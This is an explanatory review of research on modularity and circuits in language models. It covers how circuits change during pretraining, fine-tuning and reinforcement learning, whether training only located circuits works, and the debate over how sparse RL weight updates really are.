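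One proposed advantage is that a task made up of separate sub-tasks is easier to learn in parts. If each of two halves has 1,000 possible settings, searching them separately takes at most 2,000 attempts, while searching them together could take a million. But neither evolution nor training usually scores the halves separately. If one half works and the other doesn't, the overall error is still large, and training may alter the half that was already right. This objection is weaker when each half has its own outputs and therefore its own error, as with the two sums that Csordás and colleagues' networks learned in almost separate weights. A language model doesn't have separate outputs for each sub-task.

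There is also direct evidence that having a task that splits into separate parts isn't enough to make a network modular. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes an experiment in which Clune and colleagues evolved networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. The task could be solved by judging the left and right sides separately and then combining the answers. But selecting for performance alone produced non-modular networks that were slow to adapt to new environments. When Clune and colleagues also selected for fewer connections, the networks became modular. Penalties on connections have a similar effect in trained networks, as the experiments on training methods designed to separate functions showed.

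How connections change may also matter. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) found that mutations that multiply connections by random numbers lead to modules when the goal itself has separate parts, while mutations that add random numbers rarely do. Multiplication hardly changes a connection that is already near zero, so weak connections tend to stay weak. One reason for caution about applying the biological results to neural networks is that training adds to the weights, although not at random.

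Another conjecture is that noise favours modules, because a modular solution may tolerate more disturbance. This could help explain why dropout sharpened the clusters that Filan, Hod and colleagues found. No one has decisively tested any of these explanations in a large language model.

### Circuits that change while a model learns language

Li and Subramani tracked circuits through the training of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters whose developers published intermediate versions. They used ten versions, or checkpoints, from a run of about 4 trillion tokens. Eight come from the main stage of training. The other two each went through a short final stage on about 51 billion tokens of selected data, with a falling learning rate.

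For each task, they found circuits for 500 examples and again measured reuse, or how much the examples share components. This time a component had to appear in 95% of the examples' circuits, instead of 50%, to count as part of the task's circuit.

Reuse peaked at between 44% and 67%, depending on the task, within the first 32 billion tokens, less than 1% of training. An example's circuit has about 27 components, so about 12 to 18 recurred. Most of the later drop came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main stage, reuse stayed between 19% and 26% for the IOI task and below 20% for the others.

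This could mean that the model starts with general mechanisms and later develops different ones for different examples, or that the components that recur early are the ones that affect the output most, whatever the input. The second explanation is plausible because, for most of the main stage, the model's accuracy was near chance on addition, the science questions and the questions about the colour of an object, so the circuits found for those tasks during that time weren't mechanisms for doing them.

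IOI provides better evidence that mechanisms change. Its larger circuit, based on the top 30% of components for each example, was necessary from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage: without it, the model lost 50% to 70% of its accuracy beyond what it lost when a random set was removed. After the final stage, that figure was 9% to 13%. Roughly 1% more training had greatly reduced the model's dependence on the components that recur across examples. The model may have spread the function over more components or gained backups for the recurring ones, but these measurements don't distinguish the two.

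*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows a single circuit more closely, in Pythia-1b, and shows that a behaviour can stay stable while the parts that produce it change. The model learns early in training to make verbs agree with their subjects, but the circuit keeps changing after that. At first, a head in layer 15 carries most of the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Later, a head in layer 13 takes over, and fewer neurons represent the subject. Many other neurons in the circuit that once sent their signal through the first head come to use the second as well.

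### Circuits that move during fine-tuning

After learning from general text, most models go through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples include the answers the model should give. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B during supervised fine-tuning. They trained each model on a target task while also training it to maintain its performance on general science questions. They made ten passes through the data and examined the model's circuits 20 times in each pass.

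Their units are single weight matrices, such as the one that determines what an attention head looks for. They estimate the causal effect $I(e)$ of each connection $e$ between two matrices by patching it and recording how much the output changes. The circuit distance between the weights before training, $\theta$, and after it, $\theta'$, is

$$CD=\sum_e\left|I_\theta(e)-I_{\theta'}(e)\right|.$$

If three connections have effects of 5, 3 and 0 before training and 1, 3 and 4 afterwards, the distance is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. Chen and colleagues then rescale this distance so they can compare tasks.

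Circuit stability measures how consistent the circuit is at one moment. The team draws two random subsets of the task's examples, each containing 20% of them, finds a circuit for each, and ranks all the connections by their effects. Stability is the average correlation between the two rankings,

$$CS=\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(C_s,C_{s'})\big].$$

High distance with high stability would mean that a well-defined mechanism has moved to new connections. If stability is low, the model may still be learning the mechanism.

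The next table gives results for Mistral-7B. The model began with less than 40% accuracy on each of the first three tasks. For the last three, Chen and colleagues used only examples that the model already answered correctly.

| Task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Grammatical agreement | 1.89 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
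| Logical expressions | 1.35 | 1.11 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Sentiment, already correct | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Pronoun reference, already correct | 1.06 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Pronoun gender, already correct | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The attention parts moved more than the MLP parts on every task here except pronoun gender. Chen and colleagues connect this with earlier research proposing that attention carries out skills and MLP blocks store facts. The MLP distance was 0.46 and 0.41 in two factual tasks, compared with 0.84 and 0.74 in two tasks that mostly use attention.

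Circuits also moved on examples that the model had already mastered. The attention distance for these examples averaged about 60% of the distance for the unmastered tasks, and the MLP distance averaged almost 90%. The model had no room to improve on these examples, and its accuracy on them fell by 3 to 7 points. Removing the second training goal didn't stop the movement. In a separate experiment on repeating patterns, the attention distance was 1.43 without any other task and 1.85 with ten other tasks.

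Some of the apparent movement must be measurement error. Two subsets of examples give different circuits even when the weights don't change, so measurements at two different times would differ too. The attention circuits are less stable, which alone would tend to increase their distance. The model also has about 4,000 attention matrices by Chen and colleagues' count, but only 64 MLP matrices. The distance sums effects over connections, and its published definition doesn't correct for the number of connections.

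Measurement error probably isn't the main cause, however, because when the team raised the number of IOI examples from 500 to 100,000, the attention distance only fell from 1.57 to 1.50, even though attention stability rose from 0.55 to 0.70. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning adds and removes connections, mainly in the middle layers, and changes the early layers very little. The movement itself seems well established, but the claim that attention moves more than MLP blocks needs to be checked against repeated measurements of an unchanged model.

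### Locating a part and training only that part

Skills can move to different weights during training, which is a problem for a common way of adapting models. Developers locate the circuit for a skill, freeze all the other weights and train only the circuit, hoping to change the skill without damaging anything else. If training would naturally have moved the skill outside the circuit, they may have frozen weights it needed.

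Chen and colleagues tested this by training only the 800 matrices in a task's circuit, about a fifth of the total. For comparison, they trained 800 randomly chosen matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. On arithmetic, training the circuit worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training the random set. When they repeated the comparison with 500 to 4,000 matrices, arithmetic accuracy was 71% to 76% with circuit matrices and 72% to 75% with random ones. The benefit evidently came from training fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

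To test whether outdated circuits were to blame, the team first fine-tuned the whole model and found the circuit in the result. They then went back to the original model and trained only the matrices in that later circuit. This considerably improved accuracy on both arithmetic and the science questions. The result supports their explanation, but the method isn't practical because finding which weights to train requires a full training run. The main limitation is that they report this experiment only for arithmetic.

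Location helped slightly more with removing factual knowledge than with removing a skill. When the goal was to make the model fail questions about hazardous biology, training the located matrices gave an error rate of 73.6%, compared with 71.6% for random ones. For the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, the rates were 95.5% and 95.2%. Chen and colleagues argue that location appears to work in research on deleting knowledge because that knowledge is mostly in MLP blocks, which move less. The larger difference for factual knowledge fits this explanation, but it is only two percentage points.

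Freezing most of the weights didn't keep the circuits in place. In the biology experiment, training only the located matrices instead of the whole model raised the distance from 0.84 to 1.05 for attention matrices and from 0.57 to 0.74 for MLP matrices. A frozen matrix can have a different effect on the output because its inputs have changed or because later matrices use its output differently, so it is still sensitive to the rest of the network in the first section's sense. Freezing a circuit to protect it therefore doesn't guarantee that it will keep doing the same job.

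### Reinforcement learning and the original circuit

The type of training may affect how far circuits move. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Researchers have found that models often lose less of their existing ability after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues asked whether this is because reinforcement learning leaves more of the original circuit in place (*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, 2026).

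One study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, producing one model with supervised learning and another with reinforcement learning. To find a circuit in each of these models and in the original, it learned a mask that selected as few attention heads as possible whose activations would change the model's answer when swapped with those from another prompt. The supervised model's circuit contained 52% of the heads in the original model's circuit, and the reinforcement learning model's contained 68%.

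These figures need to be compared with chance because the circuits are so large. The original circuit has 297 heads, which is 51.6% of the total, so the model has 576 heads. A random set of $n$ heads would contain, on average, $n/576$ of the heads in the original circuit.

| Model | Heads in circuit | Overlap expected by chance | Reported overlap | Share of the possible gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
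| Supervised fine-tuning | 265 | 46% | 52% | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 51% | 68% | 34% |

The last column divides the gain over chance by the largest gain possible. For the supervised model, this is (52 − 46)/(100 − 46), or 11%. Its circuit contains only about 18 more of the original heads than a random circuit would, while the other model's contains about 49 more. The gain of 18 heads is still unlikely to be luck, since it is about three standard deviations above the mean for random sets. The difference between the two kinds of training therefore survives this correction and is even larger in relative terms. But it is misleading to say that the supervised model kept half of the original circuit, because a random circuit would have kept almost as much.

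It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning preserved anything. Rojas Nunez and colleagues say they first trained the supervised model and then applied reinforcement learning to it. About 154 of the original heads were in the supervised model's circuit, and about 202 were in the final model's. If the second stage began from the supervised model they measured, at least 48 heads must have left the circuit and then returned. They suggest that reinforcement learning can restore disrupted parts of a circuit, and in another comparison the overlap under reinforcement learning rose from 69.8% to 72.5% between the first and second passes through the data. But they describe both kinds of training in that comparison as starting with the original circuit intact, which is hard to reconcile with training one model from the other.

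Variation in the search could also make heads appear to leave and return. Makou and colleagues found that repeating a circuit search with similar data produces different circuits that do the same job. If two searches on the original Qwen model overlapped by only 75%, for example, an overlap of 68% after training would be close to no change. Rojas Nunez and colleagues would need to report the overlap between repeated searches on the original model. They would also need to continue the supervised training for as long as the reinforcement learning, to separate the effect of the method from the effect of more training.

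The circuits don't directly explain forgetting either, because the team found them using chemistry questions from the new task. The tests of forgetting covered common sense, factual accuracy, following instructions and writing code. A model could keep its original circuit for chemistry and lose its circuit for code, or the reverse.

### The small share of weights that reinforcement learning changes

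Other research compares a model's weights before and after training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning changed only about 5% to 30% of a model's weights, while supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%. The reinforcement learning result held for ten models and seven training methods, including some that learn from pairs of better and worse answers collected beforehand.

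The number of weights that changed seemed to depend more on the kind of data than on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had generated itself changed only about 9% of the weights, while training on preference pairs unlike anything the model would write changed more than 90%. Text to which a model already assigns high probability apparently requires little adjustment.

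Mukherjee and colleagues then returned to the original model and trained only the weights that had changed in the first run. The result matched or exceeded the fully trained model on every test, and between 90% and 94% of its weights were within 0.00001 of the fully trained model's. In two runs with different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. They concluded that reinforcement learning concentrates on a small, consistent sub-network while the remaining weights are "effectively inert".

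Later research disputes this interpretation because of how computers store weights. Most models use a format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, point out that rounding erases a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's value, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. A typical reinforcement learning step changes a weight by about 0.000003, so the stored value would change only after roughly 26 steps in the same direction.

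They measured this in five models. About 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the stored values stayed the same from one step to the next. They also cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which found that this sparsity disappears when training uses a more precise 32-bit format throughout. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise notes that updates in 32-bit format can change every weight.

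*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also criticises the original measurement. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, whatever their size. For a weight near 0.001, the smallest change that bfloat16 can store is about 0.000008, so their test would miss it. Using a test that adjusts for the size of the weights, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed between 8% and 64% of the weights in the models they examined, while supervised fine-tuning changed at least 81%. Reinforcement learning therefore still changed fewer weights, as it did in *Sparsity Curse* (2026), but the figure of 5% to 30% isn't a general rule.

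Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. The training software keeps a precise copy of each weight, in which small changes accumulate, so steady pushes in one direction would eventually change the visible weight. They found that the visible changes form stripes in the weight matrices, in similar places across five runs with different data and methods. In one layer, the overlap between runs (Jaccard index) was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 by chance. They attribute this to the structure of the original model, which steers training away from the directions in which its weight matrices are strongest.

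The two accounts are compatible, since Miahi and Belilovsky mostly compare consecutive steps, while Zhu and colleagues compare the start and end of a whole run. Rounding may still explain part of the overlap between runs. Small weights need only small changes to reach a new stored value, and every run from the same model starts with the same small weights. So the same weights would tend to show changes in every run, even if training applied updates of equal size to all the weights.

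### Why the changed weights need not be a separate part

Mukherjee and colleagues report that the changes from reinforcement learning are spread across almost every weight matrix and every layer. Within each matrix, the changes are nearly full-rank, so they affect almost every direction the matrix can use. Even if the 5% to 30% figure were exact, then, it wouldn't show that reinforcement learning had found or created a module.

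Training only the changed weights also doesn't test whether they are sufficient in the sense of the first section, because the other weights, frozen at their original values, still take part in every computation. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, and training changes the 2 to a 4. The new output depends on the unchanged 3 as much as on the 4.

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning succeeds with many different random selections of trainable weights, in tests on reasoning tasks with Qwen models. Chen and colleagues similarly found that a random set of matrices worked as well as the located circuit. The choice still matters somewhat, since Zhu and colleagues got much worse results when they trained only the weights most important to a matrix's strongest directions. But if many selections work, the weights that happen to change in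 one run are just one of many sets that could have stored what the model learned.

Restoring all the changed weights to their original values wouldn't show whether they work independently of the rest. Undoing any training removes only what the model learned from it and leaves earlier abilities as they were, even if the training changed every weight. A more informative experiment would teach a model two new skills in one run, restore only some of the changed weights, and check whether one skill disappears while the other survives.
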